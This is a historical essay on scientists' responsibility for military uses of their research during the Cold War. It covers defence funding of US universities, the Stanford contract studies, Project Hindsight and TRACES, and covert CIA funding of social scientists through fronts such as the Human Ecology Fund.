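# Scientists' responsibility for military uses of their research: lessons from the Cold War

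## Dual use, and how defence money reached universities

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their allies, from the late 1940s to 1991. Both governments had seen radar and the atomic bomb change the Second World War, and afterwards they kept funding science on a scale nobody had tried in peacetime. In the United States, much of the money went to universities, where professors used it to build particle accelerators, train graduate students and study subjects such as cosmic rays and proteins. Some professors also designed weapons or advised the officials who ordered them. For forty years scientists argued about whether they were responsible for how armed forces used their results, and whether they could do anything about it.

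Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends. The term appears most often in export law. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Union's list of dual-use items includes nuclear materials, computers, telecommunications, lasers and avionics. A firm needs a licence to export anything on the list. It also needs one to export unlisted dual-use goods if someone intends to use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, presumably because no list could name everything a weapons programme might use.

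A downstream application is a use that someone, usually not the researcher, has actually made of a result after its release, whereas dual use refers to the uses a result could have. A paper on semiconductors might lead to hearing aids, missile guidance, both, or nothing.

Basic research is done to understand something, without a specific product in mind. The US Defense Department defines applied research as "systematic study to understand the means to meet a recognized and specific need", a definition reprinted in the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022). The department now budgets for basic research under code 6.1 and applied research under code 6.2. The Congressional Research Service lists eight such codes, with later ones covering work such as prototypes and system development.

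The line between basic and applied research is less firm than the codes suggest, because the same project can be basic to the scientist and applied to the funder. Laufer, a defender of military funding who wrote during the Vietnam War, describes a university scientist who had Navy money to study the sweat glands of Aboriginal Australians. The scientist saw this as basic biology. When a senator asked why the Navy was paying, the answer was that these people perspire very little, and that knowing why might help undersea crews living in confined spaces, where water vapour builds up. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005), which drew on interviews with about 140 programme managers and researchers, reached a similar view. It advised the department to stop asking whether a researcher had specific applications in mind, since managers who took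 that test literally would have to turn away anyone who could see a use for the work.

Scientists may legally share the results of classified research only with people who hold a security clearance, meaning the government has vetted them. A government can classify basic research as well as applied research, and plenty of applied research is open.

### From wartime contracts to permanent patrons

Before the Second World War, American professors paid for research with foundation money and their universities' small budgets. Laufer recounts that the federal government gave universities very little outside agriculture and some geology. In 1940 President Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee to develop weapons, and the committee decided to place large projects with universities instead of relying on government laboratories and industry. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of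 University Research and Development Efforts*, calls that decision revolutionary, the first of its kind in the nation's history. A year later the Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, took over. It spent more than $330 million on more than 800 research contracts with nonprofit institutions, mainly universities.

The biggest contracts led to special laboratories, large facilities that universities run mainly for defence sponsors and that often do classified work. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on radar and drew staff from 69 academic institutions. Johns Hopkins ran the Applied Physics Laboratory, which developed proximity fuses, and the University of California managed Los Alamos, which developed the atomic bomb.

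Most of the secret campus projects closed soon after the war. A few continued off campus under university management, and new ones followed, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for air defence, and California's second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Killian adds that practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses, which is probably an overstatement. The historian Stuart Leslie's 1993 book *The Cold War and American Science*, as summarised in the essay *Science policy and the Cold War*, describes large sums for applied and classified research going into existing university contracts as well as new laboratories. It also describes protesters ending classified research on many campuses during the Vietnam years, which suggests that many universities had still allowed it until then.

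Bush wanted a civilian agency to take over the support of basic research, and a committee under him proposed one in 1945. Congress argued about the proposal for five years, and in the meantime the Navy took on that role without much of a plan. Wang, in *The History of Science in the United States* (2001), describes two camps. Vice Admiral Harold Bowen wanted a new naval research office that would develop nuclear propulsion. A group of reserve officers with technical training, known as the "Bird Dogs", wanted to continue the wartime partnership with university scientists. Bowen lost nuclear propulsion to the Bureau of Ships, and the Bird Dogs' idea soon dominated the office. Sapolsky, in *Science and the Navy*, treats the result as largely a bureaucratic accident.

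Congress established the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in August 1946. Its *Records Overview for Researchers* describes it as the government's first permanent military agency for funding civilian science in peacetime. Universities feared that federal money would bring federal control, so the ONR wrote a new kind of contract. Scientists submitted their own proposals, whereas the government had previously invited competitive bids. The Navy expected a report or, preferably, a journal article, and asked for little paperwork along the way. By 1949, according to Laufer, the office had 1,200 contracts at 200 institutions, with 3,000 scientists and 2,500 graduate students working on them.

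The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also created in 1946, took over the nuclear programme from the Army and continued to make bombs under civilian control. At first it was reluctant to fund university research. James Fisk, its director of research, warned in 1947 that it should support basic research only with great caution, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. The Atomic Energy Act also prohibited grants-in-aid. By 1953, however, the commission was the largest federal funder of unclassified research in university physics departments.

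The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, also funded research, but often wanted to keep its funding secret. In 1958 President Eisenhower set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) inside the Defense Department in direct response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, according to a history from Optica, the optics society. By then the Army and the Air Force also had research offices, which used the ONR's policies as a model. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that Bush had wanted, was founded in 1950 with a first appropriation of $225,000.

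### How large the military share was

The figures historians quote most often come from a 1987 article by Paul Forman. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, reports them in a lecture: defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the funds for basic physics research at American universities in 1949, and 98 per cent in 1954, after the National Science Foundation had opened. Total funding also grew by a factor of 25 over roughly fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War.

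Kaiser's slides for the lecture, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), label both percentages as money "from military". He is more careful in the lecture, where he explains that they include the AEC, which he calls nominally civilian but which was responsible for the nuclear weapons complex. Including the AEC makes a large difference. In the survey *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*, McMillen, a National Science Foundation official, found $17.1 million in federal money for unclassified work in the year to June 1953. The AEC gave 55 per cent of it, the ONR 27 per cent, the Air Force's research office 7 per cent and the Army's 4 per cent, so the armed services alone gave 38 per cent.

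*Government-Sponsored Research* presents the National Science Foundation's own preliminary count, which covers basic research, applied work and development in every field of science. The last two rows below are calculated from the count's dollar amounts for the year to June 1952.

| What the count covers | Defense Department | AEC | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic basic physics, 1949 (Forman, as Kaiser reports) | no separate figure | no separate figure | 96% |
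| Academic basic physics, 1954 (Forman, as Kaiser reports) | no separate figure | no separate figure | 98% |
| Federal money for unclassified basic research in physics departments, 1952–53 (McMillen) | 38% | 55% | 93% |
| Federal research and development money at nonprofit institutions, all fields, 1951–52 (*Government-Sponsored Research*) | 53% | 35% | 89% |
| The basic research within that total (*Government-Sponsored Research*) | 48% | 39% | 87% |

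The counts differ in what they include, so they do not test Forman's numbers exactly, but they make a defence-related share of about nine tenths believable. Whether to call that share "military" depends on how one views the AEC. The agency was civilian, but it built nuclear weapons, so a physicist who objected to them could take little comfort from its status. But a good deal of what it paid for on campus was particle physics. More than half of the $17.1 million in McMillen's survey, about $9 million, went to large accelerator programmes, and support for such machines came overwhelmingly from the AEC.

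In the year to June 1952, the Defense Department spent about $34 million on basic research and nearly $120 million on applied research at nonprofit institutions. Spending on basic research had fallen by almost $10 million from the year before, while spending on applied research had risen by $25 million.

### Five ways of taking part

A professor with an open grant chose a topic, worked on campus and published the results. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) supported much of Linus Pauling's work on proteins at the California Institute of Technology in this way. The ONR used only contracts until 1959, so "grant" is a loose term here, but these researchers were free to publish.

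Contract work in a special laboratory was more directed. The sponsor had a problem, such as air defence, and the university assembled people to solve it, often behind a fence. Some laboratories were in between. After the war, the Army Signal Corps gave the Columbia Radiation Laboratory $250,000 a year to continue microwave research inside Columbia's physics department. According to a history from Optica, this was enough for a staff of 20 and nearly as many graduate students.

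Paid consultants kept their university posts and worked for the government for a few days or a summer. The best known were the Jason group, academic physicists who worked through the Institute for Defense Analyses. Everyone who took a full-time weapons job at Los Alamos or Livermore knew what the laboratory made.

Covert support is money whose true source is hidden from the public and sometimes from the researcher. The CIA passed some of its money through private foundations, so a scholar could work for the agency for years without knowing it. Such a scholar had no chance to refuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold them responsible in the way they might a bomb designer.

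Under these arrangements, weapons designers knew exactly how their work would be used but could not talk about it, while grant holders could discuss their results freely but often did not know what those results would be used for. Scientists also moved from one arrangement to another. According to Kaiser's slides, 75 per cent of the physicists who finished doctorates with AEC support in 1953 took jobs with the AEC.

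### Hiroshima, and what counts as control

Scientists had worked on weapons long before 1945, but the bombing of Hiroshima that August made their responsibility a public question, because physicists had plainly made it possible for one weapon to destroy a city. Physicists were suddenly famous, and politicians wanted to hear from them. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, remarked in 1947 that physicists had "known sin". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had declined to join the bomb project, wrote that he had seen his other war work become part of something "over which I have absolutely no control". Others founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and lobbied for civilian and international control of atomic energy. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, observes that this generation mostly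 saw the matter as one of individual conscience. They worried about their own contributions and left the universities and the government as they were.

Soviet scientists had less freedom to refuse military work. The state could punish refusal with dismissal or prison, and under Stalin some engineers designed aircraft while serving sentences. An American who turned down a contract might lose money, or a career in the field. The same act can therefore have different meanings in the two countries, and a Soviet scientist's silence is poor evidence of consent.

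Wiener's word, control, needs a narrow meaning if it is to be of use. Here it means an act by scientists that changes whether, when, how or by whom their work is used. Ending one's own part in the work is something else. A physicist who resigns from a weapons laboratory may have done the right thing, but if a colleague takes over the calculation on Monday and the weapon arrives on schedule, the resignation controlled nothing. Four questions help to sort the cases:

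1. Did the scientists foresee the use?
2. Did they have a means of affecting it?
3. Did the means change the outcome?
4. Did the effect last?

The atomic scientists of 1945 show why one needs all four. They foresaw the use of the bomb better than anyone, and they had some means of influencing it, since they could petition and lobby. Their appeals against using it on a city failed, but Bridger notes that their campaign for civilian control had some success in the creation of the Atomic Energy Commission. Civilian control lasted for decades, and the commission kept building nuclear weapons throughout.

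## What military sponsors bought from open university research

Professors with open military grants mostly chose their own topics and published their results, so it is not obvious what the armed forces gained. Many of the professors believed that the services were simply paying for good science, but the officials who chose the proposals had a more specific aim, and by about 1970 they had a fairly elaborate procedure for achieving it.

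### From a soldier's radio to a research contract

Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, an article in *Science*, set out the procedure from interviews with officials and from the services' own booklets. It had four stages:

1. Each service looked at how well its troops carried out real tasks and set an operational objective. For example, a foot soldier should be able to communicate with the commander.
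2. A military laboratory or systems division turned this into a systems objective, such as a new piece of communications equipment.
3. The systems command worked out what technology the equipment would need and wrote a technical objective, such as circuits that run on very little power.
4. The service's research office compared the technical objective with the existing technology and drew up research objectives to fill the gap.

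One chain of military objectives ended in a Stanford University contract called "Micropower Integrated Circuits". The operational, systems and technical objectives were secret, so outsiders could usually see only the research objectives, which the services printed in booklets. The Army's booklet listed 51 "military themes", including "Ceramics for Structural Use" and "Gas Dynamics of Missiles and Projectiles". The Air Force and the Navy arranged theirs by scientific discipline.

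Professors then sent proposals, mostly without an invitation, and each proposal went through two reviews. Referees chosen by the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council judged the scientific merit. Scientists at the military laboratory that wanted the new capability judged whether the work would help them if it succeeded. Both groups had to approve, and the official who would monitor the contract had to declare that the proposal promised to meet a requirement in a classified list of technical objectives.

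The research offices received between four and ten proposals for each one they could fund, which probably explains why Glantz and Albers found no coercion. The offices had no need to tell anyone what to study, because they could wait for good scientists who already wanted to do research the offices would find useful. Some professors presumably also learned what the offices liked. Stanford's engineering school advised its faculty to stay in close touch with the sponsor's technical staff, noting that this would help most when a contract came up for renewal.

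### The Stanford contracts

The article grew out of a student project. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Stanford students started a programme of workshop courses in October 1969, after a spring of protest over military research. One group of graduate students surveyed professors, read contracts, interviewed military officials and searched the Defense Documentation Center's computer files for the Defense Department's short descriptions of research it funded. Leslie writes that the students were most struck by how differently the professors and the contract monitors described the same work.

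The group examined every Defense Department contract active at Stanford on 9 February 1971. Of the 111 contracts, 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million in total, and 15 were for development, worth $1.5 million. Glantz and Albers could match all but six of the research contracts with a published military objective. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a theme like structural ceramics is broad and they had to make educated guesses for the Army contracts. But they traced a few contracts further through congressional hearings and conference proceedings.

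Three of these contracts concerned helicopters, which the Army needed in Vietnam because there were no front lines and the terrain was difficult. One Stanford group worked on structural analysis for new composite materials, another on rotor noise, and another on stability and flight control. The director of defence research, John Foster, told Congress about a modified OH-6 helicopter that could fly overhead almost inaudibly against many backgrounds. The professor studying rotor noise and the Army both wanted a quieter rotor. The money for the noise and control contracts came through the Ames Research Center of NASA, the civilian space agency, under an agreement with the Army. A professor who wanted to avoid military work therefore could not rely on the name of the funding agency.

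The Navy supported Stanford's superconducting accelerator even though most of the physics that its electron beam made possible had no apparent military applications. Someone who read every physics paper from the accelerator might not have guessed why the Navy was interested. To run the machine, however, its builders had to cool large components with liquid helium until they became superconducting. Robert Frosch, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, told senators that refrigeration on this scale could lead to more compact and efficient radar and electronic warfare equipment.

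The 15 development contracts were a step closer to hardware. Universities held only 5 per cent of such contracts nationally, and industry and military laboratories held the rest. Two of Stanford's were for devices that slow signals down by carrying them as sound waves along the surface of a solid. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse. If an aircraft records the pulse, delays it slightly and sends it back, the aircraft seems further away than it is, and the radar may lose track of it. In October 1971 a trade journal described this as a prospective use of such devices and named components developed at Stanford as a way of reducing signal loss. Glantz and Albers do not show that the Stanford components went into service.

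### The night-vision dispute

The sharpest disagreement was over a contract held by William Spicer, a Stanford professor who studied amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms lack the regular pattern of a crystal, and certain metal oxides. He mainly used photoemission, in which light knocks electrons out of a sample. He chose materials because basic questions about their electronic structure were still open.

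In its entry in the Defense Documentation Center, the Army linked the disorder in these materials to their ability to emit electrons, "a crucial function of the materials used in photocathodes in night viewing devices". A photocathode is a surface that turns faint light into electrons, which the device amplifies into a picture. Spicer called the entry a misstatement of the facts and wrote that "absolutely no connection can be made" between his studies and that function.

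He later argued that amorphous germanium was too unlike practical photocathodes to teach anyone much about them. Those photocathodes were either alkali-antimony compounds or crystals such as gallium arsenide. By then he had softened a little and could not completely rule out a contribution to night vision, but he considered it very doubtful, and no more likely than one from work that the National Science Foundation or NASA supported.

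Robert Mace, who monitored the contract for the Army, defended the entry. John Dawson, chief scientist of the Army Research Office, could see why Spicer did not recognise his work in it, but rejected the claim that there was no connection. "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder," he told the students. The Army also held a conference on night vision for university researchers, and its proceedings include Spicer's paper on amorphous semiconductors. The director of the Army's Night Vision Laboratory hoped the meeting would give professors "a chance to tailor research" to help his laboratory.

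Spicer and Dawson may both have been right. Spicer's argument is about materials, which he surely understood better than the officials did. But photocathodes work by photoemission, so the Army may have wanted his method, or just a good photoemission group to consult, much as the Navy wanted the accelerator's refrigerator. Nobody traced the work to a later device, so it is unknown whether the Army got what it hoped for.

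Defence officials did not deny that the descriptions differed. In a September 1971 position paper quoted by Glantz and Albers, they explained that none of their current brochures required professors to discuss military relevance in a proposal. The department's own staff used the Documentation Center entries to screen projects for relevance. The two documents had different purposes, so they naturally read differently. This explanation is reasonable, but in giving it the officials also conceded the students' main point, that somebody checked the projects for military value and the professor had no part in the check.

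Officials had reasons for not involving professors. Edward Reilley, an assistant director of defence research, told *Science* in an interview that asking scientists to state the military uses of their work would "advertise" the department's weaknesses, and that he did not think any professor could be versed in its needs. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, worried that asking might drive away talented people. The officials who best knew the intended use had therefore decided not to raise it with the researchers, which makes it harder to blame a professor for failing to foresee a use. It does not excuse every professor, because the students obtained the entries, and a professor who wanted to know could probably have done the same.

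### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress had made officials write more about the military relevance of the research they funded. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the act that authorised military procurement and research for the 1970 fiscal year, prohibited the Department of Defense from spending those funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for the rest. A year later Congress loosened the rule to require only a potential relationship, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

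Glantz and Albers concluded that the amendment had no significant effect on the kind of work done at Stanford. Most of the contracts active in February 1971 were older than the amendment and, in their view, already met its requirements. Mace similarly told them that the new entries put into writing the principles officials had been using all along. The defence position paper, however, acknowledged some truth in the allegation that the amendment had prompted the differences between the two sets of descriptions.

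I would not put too much weight on either piece of evidence.

Officials who had told Congress that every project was relevant could hardly tell a group of students that they had made up the relevance afterwards. The survey also covered only contracts still running in February 1971, so it would have missed any that officials ended in 1970 because they could not connect them with a military function. Comparing Stanford's contracts before and after the amendment would have been a better test.

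### Military aims in recent calls for basic research

The mixing of basic science and military purpose continued after the Cold War. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the documents in which the Defense Department invites researchers to apply for money. They collected 46,175 funding calls from a government website, kept the 9,292 that came from the department, and discarded files that were not PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programmes from year to year, and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. They then read selected documents closely, mainly those about artificial intelligence.

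Several calls for basic research explicitly mention military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research, but requires a connection to long-term national security needs and includes training students for the defence workforce among its aims. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later years the interfaces were for connecting soldiers with AI systems. An Army call to historically Black colleges and universities suggests that laser remote sensing research could help with "field artillery targeting".

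Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about what they are helping to build. Their evidence is good on what the department asked for, but it cannot show what researchers did with the money, because they looked at calls and not at awards or results. Spicer's case shows how far a sponsor's description of research can be from the laboratory's. Widder and colleagues also describe their reading as indicative. They searched a collection of 7,187 documents but do not estimate how many contain battlefield language. Still, an applicant who reads a call that mentions artillery targeting gets a warning that Spicer did not get from his own proposal forms.

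### Did the money change physics?

If officials select research for military relevance across a whole discipline for twenty years, they may change the discipline's direction. Paul Forman made this argument about physics in a 1987 article, which is also the source of the well-known funding percentages. He thought that physicists had kept a feeling of autonomy while military money turned the profession as a whole towards techniques and devices and away from understanding nature for its own sake. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. Charles Townes's group built the maser, which amplifies microwaves, at Columbia, where the armed services supported the radiation laboratory. Townes had the idea in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves.

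Three defence officials had already made a similar point in a 1971 interview with the Stanford students. They said that laser physics at Stanford would have had less support without the department's interest, and that another agency would probably have paid for different types of projects. They added that theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. Officials have some reason to exaggerate their influence, but these three were in a position to know because they chose the proposals.

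The historian Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990. He agreed that physics had become closely tied to national security, but objected that Forman's argument assumes a true course that physics would have followed without the military. Kevles held that no such course exists and that physics is whatever physicists do in their circumstances. In 2006 the historian Joan Bromberg also responded to Forman, arguing that laser physicists moved back and forth between devices and fundamental questions, so a field focused on devices could still produce fundamental physics.

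There is fairly good evidence that military funding changed the mix of topics physicists studied. Kevles is right that nobody can identify the physics that would have been done otherwise, but showing that the mix changed doesn't require knowing what the ideal mix was. Forman's stronger claim, that physics became less fundamental, is much harder to establish.

In a 2015 article, the historian Benjamin Wilson studied nonlinear optics, the physics of light so intense that it changes how a material responds to it. Many of the physicists who developed the field in the 1960s also consulted for defence agencies and companies, and they carried problems from one job to another. If Wilson is right, a list of grants will miss the part of the military's influence that came through consulting.

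Oceanography, the subject of Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021), is perhaps the clearest case. The Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it needed to know how sound travels through water and what the sea floor looks like. Oceanographers learned a great deal about both. Oreskes argues that they learned much less about life in the sea, which mattered less to the Navy, and that secrecy kept useful sea-floor data from scientists who lacked clearance. Her comparison is more convincing than one between real physics and an imaginary alternative, because the neglected topics were part of the same science and their neglect can be observed.

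### How much open research reached weapons

A sponsor can influence what scientists study without getting a weapon from their research. In the 1960s the Defense Department tried to find out what it had got from research by working backwards from finished weapons. Teams of its own scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. They compared each system with its predecessor and traced what was new back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

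Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led Project Hindsight, published its main results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research with no practical need in view.

The full account, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), gives little support to the idea that open campus research was a good source of weapons. Universities contributed about 7 per cent of the new technology early in the period and about 6 per cent by its end. The university science that proved very useful was closely linked to engineering. Typical examples were inertial guidance at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory and rocket propellants at the California Institute of Technology's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both were special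 laboratories, very different from a professor working with a small grant.

However, the study's design made the contribution of undirected science look small. The teams had about three months for each system and looked only at contributions made after 1945. They counted only what was new since the previous model, so they left out any science that both models relied on. They also gave every contribution the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement to a component. The final report acknowledges much of this. Its preface says that the project had not comprehensively studied how science influences technology. It also notes that some undirected research took 20 years or more to appear in a system, compared with about nine years for basic research aimed at an assigned problem. About 92 per cent of the contributors for whom the teams had information held degrees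 in science or engineering, and the report suggests that basic research had contributed largely through what these people learned as students.

The results were awkward for agencies that paid for basic science. Daniel Greenberg, a journalist at *Science*, reported in 1966 that a draft had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern, the authors rewrote the passage to say that science contributed most when it was oriented towards a need. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 news item in *Physics Today*, reports that scientists were still criticizing the study and that federal officials doubted it had any direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general.

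The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, in which chemists trap molecules in a frozen gas to study them. Its history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895.

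| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Period | From 1945 | From the 1850s |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from research with no application in view | 0.3% | About 70% |
| Main omissions | Older science, and anything the previous model already used | Engineering after the innovation first appeared |

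People often explain the gap by the length of time each study covered. In TRACES, about 70 per cent of the research with no application in view was complete 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the research aimed at a specific application. With a 20-year limit, research with no application in view still makes up roughly half of the remaining events, so the limit accounts for only part of the difference between 70 per cent and 0.3 per cent.

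The choice of cases probably matters as much. A new kind of object, like the first video recorder, is likely to be closer to basic science than the second version of a missile. The TRACES teams also sorted their events independently and without detailed rules, so they could be generous about what counted as pure curiosity. Each sponsor got the answer that suited it, although that alone does not make either answer wrong.

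Neither study can show how often open research reached weapons, because both began with successes. The figure of two events out of 710 describes only the origins of weapons. Measuring how often undirected research led to a weapon would have required following forward all the undirected research that the department funded, including the large part that presumably led to nothing military. Glantz and Albers began with the research, but they looked for the sponsor's purpose and could not follow the results into secret programmes.

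*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened when the defence department cut its university funding, which had fallen by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s. Early-career scientists who had defence money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Fewer new PhDs joined defence companies and laboratories. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, the number of defence patents with links to science rose at first, then declined over a long period.

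The early rise may have come from scientists who took their knowledge into industry. The later decline suggests that open research had been contributing to military technology slowly, and partly through the people it trained. A search for the recent research events behind a missile would tend to miss such contributions. But patents are only a rough guide to weapons, and much else changed in the 1970s, when the Vietnam War ended. Some of the department's advisers came to a similar view of university research at the time. In November 1976 a Defense Science Board task force told the Secretary of Defense, in *Fundamental Research in Universities*, that universities were a major potential source of ideas for future defence needs and that the department should re-establish its relationship with them.

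## Intelligence agencies and the social and behavioural sciences

In the 1950s and 1960s, many psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists took CIA money believing it came from a private foundation, whereas a Stanford professor with an Army contract knew that the Army was paying. Other social scientists knew the money came from the CIA but hid this from their colleagues and the people they interviewed. The intelligence agencies mainly wanted to learn from social scientists how foreigners thought, why people rebel or defect, and how to influence them.

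### Contracts, conduits and fronts

In the simplest arrangement, the CIA contracted with a university, whose researchers and administrators knew the sponsor, usually without the public knowing. The CIA also funded research through conduits, which were real foundations that passed on its money alongside their own, and through fronts, which were organisations it set up and ran itself.

The Church Committee (1976), a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, tried to measure all this. In a passage reprinted by the anthropologist Price (2007), it looked at 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966, leaving out Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money. So did nearly half of these foundations' grants for international activities, and more than a third of those in the physical, life and social sciences.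 CIA officials had concluded in 1966 that real foundations made the best cover, because an organisation could then assure its "unwitting" members that its income was private. ("Witting" was the agency's word for people who knew.)

An internal inquiry at Harvard found that conduits for CIA money had given the university $456,000 between 1960 and 1966, according to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Financial Links*. The conduits also had other income, so the CIA may not have supplied all of it.

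The CIA sometimes got help from scholars without paying them. Price repeats a story from Alfred Meyer, assistant director of Harvard's Russian Research Center in 1952. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn occasionally sent the centre's members a memo suggesting a problem to discuss. After Meyer had answered several, Kluckhohn explained that the suggestions usually came from the CIA's local office, which would phone to ask what "you people think about such a problem". The centre had a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, so someone who looked only at its funding would have missed the CIA's involvement.

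### MIT's Center for International Studies

MIT opened its Center for International Studies in 1951, and the CIA helped to fund it from the beginning. Max Millikan, an economist, directed the centre from 1952 to 1969. According to the centre's *History*, he urged its faculty to use their scholarship to help policymakers. They studied communist societies, economic development and communication.

At least some of the scholars knew that the CIA was funding their work. For *CIA's Behavior Caper*, Greenfield (1977) interviewed Edgar Schein, an MIT social psychologist who had studied civilians released from Chinese prisons and had written a book about them with CIA money. Schein had known the source at the time, but could no longer say whether the agency had paid the centre directly or through a front. He had seen nothing wrong with the funding and told Greenfield, "The CIA was a hero."

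Some of the centre's readers were also unaware of its link to the CIA. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a senator recalled that MIT had prepared a study of foreign aid for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The senator still thought it a good study by competent people, but complained that the committee had not known that the division responsible began with a CIA grant. The complaint is fair even if the agency never altered the text, because the CIA had a stake in foreign policy and senators using the study to judge that policy could not take that stake into account.

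The centre gave up its CIA contracts in 1966, when newspapers were beginning to write about such arrangements. This ended its part in the work, but the centre had no control over how the agency used the fifteen years of research already done.

### The Human Ecology Fund

The best-documented front is the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which became the Human Ecology Fund in 1961. Its history comes largely from Marks's *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979), which draws on CIA files Marks obtained through a lawsuit. CIA director Allen Dulles had asked Harold Wolff, a Cornell neurologist who had treated Dulles's son, to find out how Chinese and Soviet interrogators "brainwashed" prisoners. Wolff offered to do much more, and in 1955 he incorporated the society with CIA money.

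In one early project, the CIA gave the Cornell group $84,175 and 100 Chinese refugees to study. The stated subject was the relation between disease and environment, but Wolff actually meant to pick out refugees who might return to China as agents. Marks doubts that any did. Wolff hired an anthropologist before learning that the agency would not clear her, and then lied to her about who was paying.

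The society soon became part of MKUltra, a CIA programme that looked for ways to control human behaviour, partly by giving people LSD without their knowledge. Cornell became uneasy about the society's expansion, and in 1957 the CIA ended its formal ties with the university. The society moved to Queens under James Monroe, who had run the Air Force's study of prisoners from the Korean War, and began to look like an ordinary foundation that funded unusual research. It spent up to $400,000 a year until it closed in 1965.

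Price traces a CIA payment to Raymond Prince, a psychiatrist who had worked in colonial Nigeria and wanted to study how Yoruba healers treated mental illness. The CIA put money into the fund, which awarded Prince $4,060 in its own name. Prince went to Nigeria and wrote about Yoruba psychiatry without knowing that the money had come from the CIA.

CIA officials had recorded their own reasons in a document that the agency declassified in 1977. They hoped to learn about drugs that Western doctors did not use, to make the fund look like a worldwide organisation, and to identify promising young people (the original noun is censored) who might interest the agency. They added that a researcher who spoke Yoruba might be useful to "project 95". Greenfield gives MKULTRA 95 as the code name for Charles Osgood's study of how people in different cultures express feelings, so officials probably hoped that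 Prince could help with that study.

The table below, which draws on Greenfield, Marks and Price, shows how much the fund's scholars differed in what they knew.

| Scholar | Work | What the scholar knew | What the CIA wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Hinkle, Cornell | Interrogation; refugees | Knew, and had signed a secrecy agreement | Interrogation methods; possible agents |
| Carl Rogers, Wisconsin | Psychotherapy | Knew it was intelligence money | His name and advice |
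| Edgar Schein, MIT | Judging proposals for the fund | Knew it was government money | Opinions on scientific merit |
| Charles Osgood, Illinois | Meaning across cultures | Accounts conflict | Better foreign propaganda |
| Jay Schulman, Rutgers | Hungarian refugees | Did not know | Why communists change sides |
| Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif, Oklahoma | Teenage gangs | Did not know | Ideas about recruiting defectors |
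| Raymond Prince | Yoruba healers | Did not know | Drugs, contacts and cover |

Price assumes that everyone listed in the fund's report for 1961–63 was unaware of the CIA's involvement, because he found no evidence that any particular scholar knew. This assumption is probably too generous. The report lists Samuel Lyerly, who worked on psychiatric rating scales. Wilse Webb, a sleep researcher who also had a grant, told Greenfield that Lyerly was an official of the fund and that people knew of his intelligence connections.

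It is less clear whether Osgood knew of the CIA's role. Marks writes that Osgood asked the CIA directly for support and that the society then contacted him. In Greenfield's account, he heard of the fund from a former boss and learned of the CIA's role from his university in October 1977. He learned from the files that the agency had decided to fund the project months before he applied. He had suspected that one colleague, who kept disappearing for hours on their trips abroad, "might be an agent for something", and CIA records show that one member of his staff knew of the agency's involvement.

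### What the agency got from harmless projects

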